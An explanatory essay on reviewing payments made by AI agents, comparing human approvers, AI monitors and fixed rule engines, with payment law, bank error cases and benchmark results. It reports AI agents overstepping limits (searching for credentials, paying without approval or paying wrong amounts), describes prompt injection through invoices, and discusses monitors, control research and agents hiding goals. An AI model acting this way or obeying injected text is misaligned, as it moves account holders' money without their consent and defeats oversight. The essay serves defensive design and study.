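# Replacing human payment approvers with automated AI monitors

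## How an agent's payment is approved, and what a reviewer can get wrong

A payment agent is an AI system that can prepare or send payments on someone's behalf. A person or company gives it a task, such as paying suppliers when their invoices fall due or booking a flight under a certain price, and the agent works out whom to pay, how much and when. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, describes this as a shift from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay". The note says adoption is at an early stage. Technology firms, card networks and banks are running trials, and a person usually still reviews a purchase before the money moves.

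A reviewer is anyone or anything that can stop a payment before it goes out, whether a person, a rule engine or an AI monitor. A person reads the request and approves or rejects it. A rule engine is ordinary software that allows or refuses a payment based on fixed conditions such as payee, amount and date. An AI monitor is a second AI model that judges each payment the agent proposes and allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person to decide, which is called a referral. People who approve payments all day tend to stop reading them, so some propose giving the job to rules or a second model. Whether that change is worth making depends heavily on what happens to a payment after the reviewer allows it.

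### The path of a supplier payment

Suppose a furniture maker owes a timber supplier $18,400. The company's agent reads the emailed invoice, matches it to the purchase order and the delivery record, looks up the supplier's bank details and drafts a payment order with a payee, an account number, an amount and a date. This draft is only a proposal that has not been sent to any bank, so no money has moved. Its contents are slightly unpredictable because the language models behind such agents can produce different outputs from the same input.

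The proposal then goes through a control, which Davidovic and Tourpe think should apply fixed rules. In their design, software compares the proposal with a mandate, a recorded permission that states what the agent may buy or pay, the limits, and when the permission expires. A proposal that fails is returned to the agent for revision or stopped. They offer this as a principle of good design, and not every existing system works this way. They also want a person to approve high-value or high-risk payments. An AI monitor could be placed at the same point. Stopping a payment here is easy because there is nothing to undo.

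If the reviewer lets the order through, the furniture maker's bank receives it, authenticates the instruction and checks that the account holds enough money. From here on a change of mind has to contend with the law. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs commercial payment orders, and the states have adopted it in nearly identical form. The text in the Maine Legislature's *Cancellation and amendment of payment order* sets out how the sender's options narrow:

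- Before its bank accepts the order, the company can cancel, provided that the notice leaves the bank a reasonable opportunity to act on it.
- After acceptance, the company needs the bank's agreement, or a rule of the payment system that allows cancellation without it.
- Once the supplier's bank has accepted, even that is not enough. The original order must also have been unauthorised, or the sender must have made one of three mistakes: a duplicate, a payee with no right to the money, or too large an amount.

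A successful cancellation at that last stage gives the supplier's bank a claim against the payee, as far as the law on mistaken payments allows, but does not return the money automatically. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a customer whose bank agrees to a late cancellation owes the bank its expenses, including lawyers' fees, whether or not the cancellation succeeds.

### How long the money stays within reach

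All of this can take days or seconds, depending on the network that carries the payment. In the United States, the slower network is the automated clearing house, or ACH, which moves transfers between banks in batches. An ordinary ACH transfer has traditionally taken one to three business days, though same-day versions now exist. According to *Reversals and Enforcement*, from Nacha, the body that writes the ACH rules, the sender has five banking days after settlement to get a reversal to the other bank. Reversals are allowed mainly for duplicate payments and for payments with the wrong payee, amount or date. None of these grounds applies if the agent paid the right supplier the right sum for timber that nobody needed. Even a valid reversal can fail, because the receiving bank has no obligation to process it and may return it for insufficient funds, according to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials*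 (2024). That would be the likely result if a fraudster had already emptied the account.

Instant transfers leave much less room to correct a mistaken payment. The United States has two such services. The Clearing House, a bank-owned company, launched RTP in 2017, and the Federal Reserve launched FedNow in 2023. According to *The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E, and Instant Payment Services* (Benton, 2025), both run around the clock, settle instantly, carry payments of up to $10 million, and do not let a sender revoke a payment. If a customer pays the wrong receiver, the customer's bank may ask for the funds back, according to a question-and-answer column in The Clearing House's *Payments Pulse* (2023). The other bank normally has ten banking days to answer, or longer if the request alleges fraud, and it may refuse. After a refusal, the customer's bank may not ask again about the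 same payment.

FedNow has one way to delay a suspect payment, but the payer doesn't control it. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (2022), the payee's bank must credit the money immediately after accepting the order. Before accepting, it may ask for more time if it has reasonable cause to believe that the payee is not entitled to the payment. The same rules let a Reserve Bank rely on the number that identifies the payee's bank, even if the name in the order belongs to a different bank. The Reserve Bank has no duty to check for a mismatch, so a wrong number that a reviewer approves may go unnoticed.

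Mistaken card purchases are much easier to undo. Suppose a consumer's agent buys a garden table by credit card and the wrong table arrives. The federal rule in *Billing error resolution*, published by the American consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, lets the consumer dispute a charge that was unauthorised, or one for goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed. The consumer has 60 days from the first statement that shows the charge, and may withhold the disputed amount while the card issuer investigates. The issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and never later than 90 days. This right does not cover complaints about the quality of goods the consumer has accepted. The card networks' own time limits are often longer. *Dispute timeframes*, a guide for merchants from the payment processor Adyen, gives cardholders 120 days in general and up to 540 in some cases. Disputes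 are common, and Visa (2026) counted 106 million on its network in 2025.

So the same lapse by a reviewer has quite different consequences on different networks. Someone who approves a bad card purchase has weeks or months in which to discover it. Someone who approves a bad instant transfer has, in practice, already made the final decision. (Who ends up paying is a separate matter, since a consumer may have a right to a refund from a bank that cannot itself get the money back.)

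### Four sources of bad payments

A bad payment is one that the account holder did not authorise or would not have wanted, whether the cause is error, manipulation or fraud. An agent can make a bad payment even when it obeys every stated condition. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, describes an agent that books a connecting flight that meets all of the traveller's specifications but leaves one hour between flights to clear customs and check the bags in again. The traveller had not told the agent to allow enough time for the connection.

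The most useful list of reasons an agent might do something dangerous comes from software engineering. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an AI monitor that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in place of the user, and it names four such reasons. Anthropic had commands and files in mind, but the list applies to payments with little change.

The agent may understand the goal and try to help, but go further than the user would approve. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent ran into a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials without asking. The equivalent in our furniture company would be an agent that finds the usual account short of funds and pays the timber supplier from the payroll account because it has access. Anthropic finds such cases hard to catch because the agent's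 reasoning isn't hostile and the action looks like sensible problem-solving.

The agent may also make a mistake. A user of Anthropic's agent asked it to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have been someone else's. An agent making payments could confuse suppliers with similar names in the same way. Paying an invoice twice is also a mistake of this kind, as is Goodwin's unusable plane ticket.

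A third source is manipulation through text that the agent reads, usually called prompt injection when the text contains instructions. A payment agent reads emails, invoices and web pages, most of them written by outsiders. If an outsider writes at the foot of an invoice that the supplier has changed banks, the agent may send $18,400 to a stranger.

Finally, the agent may be pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, although it tests every model for it. That remark covers only Anthropic's own models at the time, not agents in general. Past experience is also a poorer guide to this source than to any other, because an agent hiding such a goal has a reason to make its payments look routine.

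Anthropic observes that blocking the action is the defence in all four cases. A reviewer can stop a bad payment without knowing why it is bad, but needs something to compare it with, and that differs by case. The reviewer can catch a duplicate by checking the ledger, and a changed account number by checking last month's payment. Catching a purchase that nobody wanted requires some knowledge of what the account holder was trying to do, which neither the ledger nor the list of approved payees contains.

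### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

A reviewer can go wrong by letting a bad payment through or by stopping a harmless one. The catch rate is the share of bad payments that a reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless payments that it stops. Both rates usually rise as a reviewer becomes more suspicious. Neither rate means much without the other, since a reviewer that blocked every payment would have a perfect catch rate.

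A reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate can both look excellent even when most of its alarms are false. In a hypothetical but plausible case, 10 of 10,000 payments are bad, and the reviewer has a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. It stops 9 of the 10 bad payments and about 50 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only 9 of about 59 alarms, or roughly one in seven, are real.

In general, if *b* is the share of payments that are bad, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

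share of alarms that are real = *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, the false-alarm rate dominates this fraction. In the example, if the catch rate rises from 90% to 100%, still only one alarm in six is real. If the catch rate stays at 90% and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1%, nearly half the alarms are real. If the false-alarm rate instead rises to 5%, there are about 500 false alarms alongside the 9 real ones.

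These rates count payments, not money, so a reviewer that stops nine duplicate stationery orders and misses one transfer of $400,000 still has a 90% catch rate. The catch rate is also much harder to measure than the false-alarm rate. Someone waiting for the money will notice a false alarm, but a missed bad payment may not be discovered for months, if ever. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its coding monitor. It could test for false alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions, but it had only 52 real examples of an agent overstepping.

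### Why approvers stop looking

Approval fatigue occurs when a person becomes less attentive after being asked to approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic gives it as a reason for building the monitor and reports that users accept 93% of the coding agent's requests. That figure alone doesn't show whether users were tired or the requests should have been approved.

Rare bad cases would encourage the habit of approving without reading. If a person spent 30 seconds on each of the 10,000 payments, the work would take about 83 hours and turn up at most ten bad payments, or one for every eight hours of reading. An approver who clicks yes without reading is right 99.9% of the time, and on those payments gets the same result as a careful approver in less time. Nothing in the work corrects the habit until a bad payment is discovered, by which time an instant transfer has long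 since gone through.

Now suppose the person sees only the 59 payments that an automated reviewer has stopped. One in seven is bad, so they are worth reading carefully, and at ten minutes each, all 59 take less than ten hours. Research on AI control, which studies how to use capable models safely even if they might work against their operators, has a general version of this arrangement. A model that the operators trust, often a less capable one, checks the more capable model's work, and people spend their limited time on whatever it flags. Anthropic's coding monitor also involves a person only in exceptional cases, handing over to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The drawback of the arrangement is that the person never sees the tenth bad payment, because the automated reviewer missed it.

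## The case for keeping a person on every payment

People who want human approval on every payment would not let an automated reviewer decide which ones a person sees. They argue that a person can find out things the payment record doesn't contain, is unlikely to fall for whatever fooled the agent, and can be held accountable if the payment still goes wrong. They can argue this without claiming that approvers are quick or tireless.

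### Facts outside the payment record

Suppose the furniture maker gets a forged email in the timber supplier's name, saying that the supplier has changed banks. The agent updates the account number and drafts the $18,400 payment. The invoice matches the purchase order and the delivery record, because the timber and the debt are both real. Only the account number is false, and it appears in no document except the forged email. A clerk who calls the supplier on the number in last year's contract learns within minutes that it hasn't changed banks.

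PNC, an American bank, advises businesses to use call-back verification, which means confirming any change in a supplier's payment details by phoning a known contact. The phone number has to come from an older record, since a number in a forged email would reach the fraudster.

The fraud in this example is a form of business email compromise, a common crime in which someone poses as a colleague or supplier by email to redirect money. In the Association for Financial Professionals' *2026 AFP Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report*, which drew on 465 corporate professionals, 76% of organisations reported attempted or actual payments fraud in 2025. The association says business email compromise affected 74%. IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints, puts losses from it that year at $3 billion, second only to investment fraud. Fake requests to change a supplier's bank details are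 a large part of the problem. In a survey covered by Finextra's *New treasury pro survey shows fraud's penetration into US financial services*, 60% of respondents reported them.

Cloned voices have weakened the call-back somewhat. Citi's *AI Deepfake Fraud Defense Framework* warns that a familiar face or voice is no longer reliable proof of identity on its own, and recommends several interlocking controls rather than reliance on individual judgment. The warning applies most strongly to incoming calls. When the clerk dials the supplier's number already on file, a fraudster who can imitate the bookkeeper's voice would still have to answer that call.

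But the company's protection here comes from the phone call, and an approver can approve a payment without making one. An approver who reads the same record as an AI monitor and calls no one has no more information than the monitor. The call also doesn't have to happen on every payment, because ordinary software can detect when an account number has changed.

### A payer who confirms the payment

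Only the account holder knows some of the missing facts. The traveller whose agent booked a one-hour connection might have rejected it at a glance if the agent had shown the itinerary before paying. This is the best argument for asking the account holder rather than just anyone.

GoCardless, a British company that collects bank payments for businesses, keeps that confirmation in a system that lets a chat agent on a website arrange a payment. Its *What we learned building the UK’s first agentic bank payment* (2026) describes a live donation to the charity Trussell, made under a testing programme run by the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator. The donor tells the agent what they want to give, and the agent opens a secure form inside the chat. The donor enters and confirms their bank details in the form, where the agent cannot read them. The donor must then approve a one-off payment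 in their own banking app.

The agent can do little harm in this design. GoCardless ties the amount to the product before the conversation starts, and its own systems check whether the setup succeeded without relying on the agent. Even if someone manipulated the agent completely, it could not press the button in the donor's banking app. GoCardless also had employees try to break the demonstration in almost 400 conversations, which included fake emergencies and impersonated staff. The company says the agent always refused or steered the conversation back to donations. These results are encouraging about the agent, but the test didn't measure how often a payer would notice a wrong payment in the app.

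The live donation was made by Direct Debit, in which the payer signs a mandate once to let an organisation collect money from their account. Approval in the banking app applies only to one-off payments, so the donor confirmed the mandate, and the first payment went through a few days later. For a monthly donation through GoCardless, a person approves only the mandate, which is much less oversight than approving every payment.

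The donor is also unusually well placed to approve a payment, because they have only one to consider, they asked for it moments earlier, and the money comes from their own account. A clerk with 200 supplier payments to approve before lunch has none of these advantages.

### Dual control

Companies divide payment work through dual control, in which one person prepares a payment and another must approve it before it goes out. U.S. Bank recommends this for all payments, and PNC recommends it for significant ones.

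Dual control guards against theft as well as error. A bookkeeper who invents a supplier cannot pay it without an accomplice or an inattentive colleague. Auditors value the arrangement because they cannot re-examine every payment. They can take a sample and check that two different people signed each one, which is evidence that no employee could move money alone, though not that the second person read what they signed.

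How much a second approver adds depends on whether the two people tend to miss the same things. Suppose each would catch 80% of bad payments. If their misses are independent, only 4% get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same ones, 20% get through, the same as with one approver.

When an agent prepares the payment, a human approver looks like a good partner for it, because tricks that fool one may not fool the other. If an outsider hides a prompt injection in an invoice, in white text on a white background, the agent may obey it, while a person looking at the page sees only an invoice. A second AI model could read the hidden instruction and make the same mistake as the first. The advantage has limits, since people fell for forged emails about new bank details long before companies had payment agents. A company can also lose dual control without noticing if the employee who instructs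 the agent also approves its payments, because one person can then move money alone again.

### Someone to answer for the payment

After a bad payment, an investigator can ask the approver what she saw, whether she rang the supplier and, if not, why not. Her employer can retrain or dismiss her, which gives her a reason to be careful. An AI monitor has no job to lose, and although it can produce an explanation on request, the explanation may not accurately describe how it reached its decision.

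Mills (2026) gives this argument qualified support in *The Mills Review*, a report commissioned by the FCA's board. He writes that a human reviewer can add judgement and accountability, whereas models can give different answers to similar questions and firms may be unable to show how a model produced a result. But he cautions that human oversight can weaken when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model's output.

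I think the accountability argument for human approvers is weaker than its defenders would like, because the person who answers for a payment need not be the person who approved it. A company can make a finance director answerable for the whole system of controls, including the automated ones. What the law requires is a separate question. If an approver had only three seconds and a misleading screen, holding her responsible gives the company someone to blame but does little to protect it.

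### The Revlon payment

An error at Citibank shows how several approvers can fail together. In August 2020 the bank was responsible for passing the cosmetics company Revlon's loan payments on to its lenders. It meant to send them $7.8 million in interest but sent roughly $900 million, most of it principal that was not due for another three years.

Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the resulting lawsuit in New York, found that Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to make the intended payment. Staff had to enter it as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to a "wash account" so that it stayed inside the bank. To divert it properly, they had to change three settings, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund", but the contractor who entered the payment changed only "principal". The appeals court in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) kept the substance of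 Furman's findings.

A second contractor checked the entry, and a Citibank manager gave the final approval. All three believed that the one setting was enough to keep the principal in the bank. The manager confirmed that it was selected and wrote back that the principal was going to the internal wash account. Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, without giving the amount. They expected this warning because the interest was supposed to leave.

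Three independent reviewers who each caught 80% of bad payments would together miss fewer than one in a hundred. The three who approved this payment shared a false belief about the software, so their three reviews gave no more protection than one. A fourth colleague with the same training would probably have approved it too.

Citibank discovered the error the next day, but some lenders refused to return about $500 million. Furman ruled in their favour in 2021. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) points out that the mistake would have cost the bank that sum had the ruling stood. The appeals court overturned the ruling, and Law360's case page *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (begun in 2020) records settlements with all ten lenders in December 2022. Recovering the money took more than two years. Lake (2025), in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake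 is a warning*, also attributes a $400 million regulatory fine to the episode.

### The $81 trillion credit

The later error began with four transactions totalling $280, bound for a customer's escrow account in Brazil. Gandel and Franklin (2025) report in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* that a sanctions screen blocked the payments in March 2024. Citi soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen, where the amount field was pre-filled with 15 zeros. The employee needed to delete the zeros but did not. A second official, who was assigned to check the transaction before it was processed the next morning, also missed the error. Citi credited the customer's account with $81 trillion, about 540 times its own market value.

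A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the mistaken credit 90 minutes after it posted. The first two employees had looked at the entry itself, not at its effect on the books. Citi reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left the bank.

Defenders of human review can fairly count the third employee's catch as a success, but it came ninety minutes after the payment had posted. That is soon enough for a transfer between two of a bank's own ledgers, but far too late for an instant payment to a stranger. Citi told Estrada (2025), in *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*, that other controls would have stopped a payment of this size from leaving the bank. Citi concluded from the episode that it should continue to eliminate manual processes.

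Neither case shows how often human approvers catch bad payments, because newspapers and courts seldom hear about the ones they stop. Gandel and Franklin found that Citi had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before, but banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there is no comprehensive public count.

### Fewer decisions, better presented

Defenders of human approval can reply that Citigroup's approvers needed better screens and that removing the approvers would have solved nothing. If the manager in the Revlon case had read the single line "$900 million will leave the bank; the interest due is $7.8 million," he would almost certainly have stopped the payment. An approver who saw the $280 requested beside the $81 trillion entered would almost certainly have stopped that payment too. Defenders add that approvers should face fewer such decisions, so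 that each gets proper attention. Mills likewise says firms must decide where they need human approval and what reviewers should see.

The Citigroup cases are strong evidence for presenting payments more clearly to approvers, but much weaker evidence for giving approvers fewer decisions. The Revlon transfer was a single unusual transaction that already had three people handling it, and the $81 trillion went through a screen that staff rarely used. Nothing in either account suggests that reviewing many harmless requests had tired the approvers. Controlled studies of human approvers are needed to determine whether approval fatigue lowers the catch rate, and by how much.

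The case for showing approvers clearer information also partly supports automation. Once software can work out that $900 million is about to leave when only $7.8 million is due, it can hold the payment without waiting for anyone to notice. A person is still needed to investigate the discrepancy, because Revlon may have decided to repay its loan early, and someone has to call and ask.

Having approvers review fewer payments gives up more of the human check, because something other than the approver must then choose which payments the approver sees. PYMNTS reports one such approach from Emily Nash-Walker of Tungsten Automation, which sells invoice software. In it, routine supplier payments go through automatically, while large amounts and other exceptions can still go to a person. An $18,400 payment to a regular timber supplier would look routine even if the account number had changed. Unless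 the software flagged the change, the clerk who would have phoned to check would never see the payment.

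## The case for fixed rules enforced outside the model

Ordinary software can easily detect a changed account number. If the furniture maker's rule engine stores the timber supplier's account number and blocks payment to any other, the forged email fails however convincing it is. Supporters of fixed rules argue from cases like this that it is better to check a few facts on every payment than to depend on a reviewer who might judge one invoice well and the next badly.

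Proponents of fixed rules also want the check to run outside the model. A company could write "pay only approved suppliers" into the agent's instructions, but a prompt injection in an email might override them. A rule engine between the agent and the bank reads only the payment order, so the email can't override its rules.

### How a rule engine decides

Suppose the furniture maker gives its agent a mandate to pay suppliers. The mandate includes an allowlist, which is a list of the payees the agent may pay, with an account number for each. It caps payments at $20,000 each and $50,000 a day, and it expires on 31 December. For each invoice, someone in purchasing also records the exact amount the company has agreed to pay, here $18,400. When the agent proposes a payment, the rule engine checks that:

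1. the account number belongs to a payee on the allowlist;
2. the amount is no more than $20,000;
3. the day's payments, including this one, come to no more than $50,000;
4. the mandate is still in force;
5. the amount matches the recorded approval to the cent, and no earlier payment has used that approval.

The genuine payment passes all five checks and goes to the bank, but the payment to the forged account fails the first check. If the agent swaps two digits and proposes $18,040 instead of $18,400, only the fifth check stops it. That check is also the only one that stops the agent from paying the invoice twice, because the two payments would total $36,800, which is well within the daily cap.

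Caps matter most where nobody can approve an exact amount in advance, for example when the agent reorders packaging as stock runs low. The company needs the daily cap because an agent could otherwise avoid the limit on single payments by splitting a large payment. The rule engine has to keep its own running total of the day's payments, since the agent could miscount.

A payment that fails a check can be referred to a person instead of refused. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard format in which each rule allows an action, denies it or refers it to a person. Any exception to a rule must have a named approver, a stated reason and an expiry time. The furniture maker could use a exception to pay an emergency plumber without permanently adding the plumber to the allowlist.

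A rule engine gives the same answer every time it checks the same order against the same records. An auditor can submit a $20,001 payment against a $20,000 limit, see it rejected, and be fairly confident that the next one will be rejected too. A human approver who rejects the first payment might still miss the next one through inattention.

### Mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a public standard for such permissions. It has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. AP2 is meant more for shopping than for supplier invoices. It began with "pull" payments such as cards, and its developers list real-time bank transfers as a later step.

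AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker, including the shopper's own agent. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires all checks to run in deterministic code, meaning software that gives the same output for the same input. It also requires the user's consent screen to run without a language model.

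The protocol splits permission into two mandates. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the payee, the amount and the card or account, and goes to the firms that handle the payment. One of these firms is the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which holds the user's payment details and releases them for a purchase.

When the user is present, the agent fills a cart and the merchant signs it. The user sees the final cart and price on the trusted screen and approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint. A cryptographic code ties the approval to that cart, so verification fails if the price later changes. The user therefore approves an exact amount, much like in the fifth check above.

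Purchases in the user's absence work differently. Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100:

1. The agent drafts a set of limits, which may cover acceptable products, merchants, a maximum price and a date range. For repeat purchases, they can also set a total budget and a frequency.
2. The user approves the limits on the trusted screen and leaves. The result is an open mandate, so called because it doesn't yet refer to a particular cart. It names the agent's cryptographic key, so that nobody else can use it, and AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still allows the agent to finish.
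3. When the price falls, the agent fills a cart and signs a closed mandate for that cart and that amount.
4. The credential provider compares the closed payment mandate with the limits and releases a payment token only if it complies. The merchant checks the goods against the limits in the same way, and the merchant's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that cart.

The checking software treats any limit it doesn't recognise as a failure. The merchant or credential provider can also bring the user back to approve the final purchase.

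In this second mode, the user approves a range, not the exact amount that leaves the account. The agent also drafts the limits, so a confused or manipulated agent may propose generous ones. Because the user makes one decision instead of many, a single careless approval covers every purchase those limits permit.

The protocol is weaker at preventing the reuse of mandates. An agent must not use the same open mandate for a second cart unless it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed, but the agent's side is mainly responsible for following this rule. The AP2 documentation suggests that ordinary code should guard the agent's signing key, but it permits rather than requires credential providers and processors to reject overlapping mandates. This seems to place too much trust in the agent's side, since the design treats the agent as a potential attacker.

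### A test with and without the rules

The protocol's documents describe a design but don't measure how well it works. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, measured a rule engine by running the same attacks with and without it. The attacks came from a public contest, held between March and August 2026 with a $6,500 prize pool, in which people tried to talk a payment agent at a simulated bank into breaking its payment rules. Uchibeke replayed the contest's 4,371 attempts on 14 models from eight developers.

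Uchibeke tested the same models, with the same prompts and settings, under two conditions. In one, any payment the model requested went ahead, while in the other a rule engine first checked the request against the policy. The payment record showed whether money had moved, so nobody had to judge the outcome.

The contest had five levels with different policies. The main comparison uses the three restricted levels, where the policy allowed only some payees. One had three approved payees and a cap of $2,500. The other two each had one approved payee and a lower cap, and one of them also required an audit code.

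| Runs at the three restricted levels | Model alone | With the rule engine |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a payment request | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs that paid a forbidden payee | 140 | 0 |

The totals differ because some combinations of model and attack were incomplete. In the 68,970 combinations that ran in both conditions, the models paid a forbidden payee 105 times without the rule engine and never with it.

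With the rule engine, 25,370 runs still included a successful payment, so the engine didn't reach zero by refusing every payment. It denied only 187 of the 25,640 payment requests it received, 148 because of the payee and the rest because of an invalid amount, an exceeded limit or a missing audit code.

Still, the zero result mainly confirms that the software worked and that every payment passed through it, since a working allowlist blocks any payment to someone who isn't on it. Uchibeke acknowledges this and adds that such a check fails if the policy is wrong or too broad, or if the agent can bypass it.

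The 140 is more informative because it measures how much the rules had to add. It amounts to about one run in 550 under deliberate attack. Five of the 14 models never paid a forbidden payee at these levels, but choosing one of them would be an unreliable substitute for rules. They requested payments about as readily as the others, and different attacks might have succeeded against them.

The attacks were also less varied than one would expect from the number of runs. All 140 forbidden payments came from 24 of the 790 contest sessions at these levels, 67 of them from a single session. Uchibeke therefore calculates the uncertainty by session. If an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 790 sessions, the upper limit is 0.38%.

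In a separate test, the policy allowed no payments, but the prompt told the model to request one anyway. Without the rule engine, the models made a payment in 5,362 of 22,320 runs, compared with none in 20,109 runs with it. This confirms that the engine can block a model that keeps requesting payments, but it doesn't show that anyone tricked the model.

Uchibeke also had two AI models, Grok 4.6 and Mistral Medium 3.5, read the transcripts and decide whether a violation had occurred. Checked against the payment record, Grok found 99.1% of the confirmed violations and raised 3 false alarms, while Mistral found 64.4% and raised 139. AI monitors therefore can't be assumed to be equally accurate.

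But the audit is hard to interpret. Mistral missed 3,356 cases, which implies a total of about 9,400, far more than the 140 at the restricted levels and the 5,362 at the no-payment level combined. The total apparently includes payments from the easiest level, where the policy allowed any payee. Some of Mistral's misses may therefore be permitted payments that it declined to call violations. Uchibeke also planned to compare the judges with human labels on about 300 cases, but did not finish that work.

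Uchibeke founded the company that develops the rule engine, and designed, ran and analysed the study, but the published data and scoring code let others recompute the main counts. The larger limitation is that every payment request came from an attack. Without ordinary invoices, the study can't give a false-alarm rate, and the 187 denials can't be used to estimate one. An allowlist is also much easier to run for a bank with at most three approved payees than for a company that takes on new suppliers every week.

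### Payments that didn't wait for approval

Agents also get payments wrong when nobody is attacking them. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks, with eight attempts at each task. In some tasks, the agent had to queue a payment for approval and wait until someone approved that particular action and amount.

Rupawalla audited nine of these tasks, counting only the attempts in which the agent went ahead with the action. Gemini 4 Argon broke the approval requirement in 17 of 64 attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol in 13 of 63, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11 of 61 and Grok 4.7 in none of 67. In 31 of the 41 failures the agent had no approval, and in the other ten it moved a different amount from the one approved. In one attempt, Gemini saw that its revised request was still pending and transferred $51,800 when the existing approval covered only $43,650, though it waited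 in another attempt at the same task.

Grok's clean record warrants some caution because Grok also played the bank employee in all these tasks. Rupawalla acknowledges that using the same simulator for all four models doesn't rule out bias.

A rule engine that compared each payment with the approval record could in principle have stopped all 41, although Rupawalla didn't test one. Five of those cases also show a drawback of exact matching. Sol repaid a truck loan with the correct sum, $33,953.34, but the approval was for $33,973.81, so an exact-match rule would have blocked the payment. The bank would then have had to correct the approval, which is a nuisance, but the approver would have known how much was being paid.

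In November, *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reported a much more reassuring result. Three models each handled 100 retail cases, such as cancelling an order or changing an address, once with the action approved and once with it rejected. The models carried out none of the 300 rejected actions and left seven of the 300 approved ones unfinished.

Better models alone do not explain the second study's lower rate, because GPT-6.1 Sol took part in both. It failed on about 21% of the audited banking tasks in the first study, but carried out none of its 100 rejected actions in the second. Deng and colleagues consider the second result compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%. Neither study drew a random sample of real work, and retail orders differ from bank payments, so these rates are not directly comparable.

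The studies' designs suggest a better explanation. Deng and colleagues clearly refused the model permission to take a specific action. In Bank-World, the agent was in the middle of a longer job and had to notice that approval hadn't arrived, or that it covered a different amount. An agent can obey every refusal and still pay before anyone has answered. A rule engine should therefore require a recorded approval before it releases a payment, rather than just check that nobody has objected.

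Deng and colleagues also found failures in the ordinary software around the models. They tested 59 publicly shared workflows for n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. Four carried out the protected action after a person had chosen "Reject", and three of those four never checked which button the person had pressed.

In another test, a user approved a simulated bank transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account. A different payment settled first, so the transfer would no longer leave that reserve. The software sent it anyway in all four such runs with each model. Fixed code can therefore be consistently wrong, and a condition met at approval may no longer hold when the money leaves.

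### Approved payees and unwanted payments

Even a correctly installed rule engine can only compare a payment with what someone has written down. It can't check whether the company owes the money or wants what it is buying. If the agent orders twice as much timber as the workshop needs, from the usual supplier and within the cap, the payment will pass every check on payee, amount and date.

The contest data contain a large example of this problem. All 25,370 runs with successful payments under the rule engine began with a message from someone trying to misuse the agent. The engine allowed the payments because they met the policy. Most may have been harmless, since 24,814 of the runs came from the level whose prompt told the agent to pay the approved payee when the request had a valid code. But Uchibeke did not determine whether anyone was entitled to the money. The study shows that the rule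 engine stopped payments to forbidden payees, but not what share of all bad payments it caught.

Bank-World reports several errors of this sort. In one task, Rupawalla found that Opus paid two suppliers $19,200 and $13,600 in five of eight attempts, though it was authorised to pay only instalments of $6,720 and $4,760. Both suppliers were correct and both payments would have been under the furniture maker's $20,000 cap, but a rule requiring the exact authorised amount would have caught them.

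In another task, the agents charged a customer twice for the same fees in 27 of 32 attempts, first by deducting the fees from a credit and then by charging them separately. A rule that checks for two identical payments would not have caught this error.

Rules that fix exact amounts help less when the agent's job is to calculate the amount. One task required the agent to divide $40,000 among three business partners. In 15 of 32 attempts, the payments added up to exactly $40,000 but gave one partner $165 too much at the others' expense. An exact-amount rule would have caught this error only if someone had already calculated the correct shares, which would have left little need for the agent to calculate them.

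The allowlist can also be wrong. If a clerk believes the forged email and replaces the timber supplier's account number on the list, the rule engine will approve the payment to the fraudster and refuse the genuine one. The call to the supplier should therefore happen when someone changes the list. Such changes are likely to be much rarer than payments, so the caller has more time to do it properly.

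### How far limits cap the loss

Supporters of fixed rules can accept these objections and still argue that the rules limit the loss. The AP2 documentation says that if a prompt injection leads an agent to make poor purchases, the limits bound the worst case. This is a good argument because human approval alone sets no such bound. A $10 million cap on the money actually leaving the bank would have stopped Citibank's mistaken Revlon payment, whatever its three approvers believed about the software.

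An allowlist also limits who can receive money. If the agent overpays a regular supplier by mistake, the supplier will usually return the excess or credit it to the next invoice, which a stranger with a forged invoice will not do. The allowlist protects much less against a supplier that is cheating.

A cap per day does not cap the total loss, though. If bad payments can continue until someone notices them, the worst case is roughly

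maximum loss = daily cap × days until discovery.

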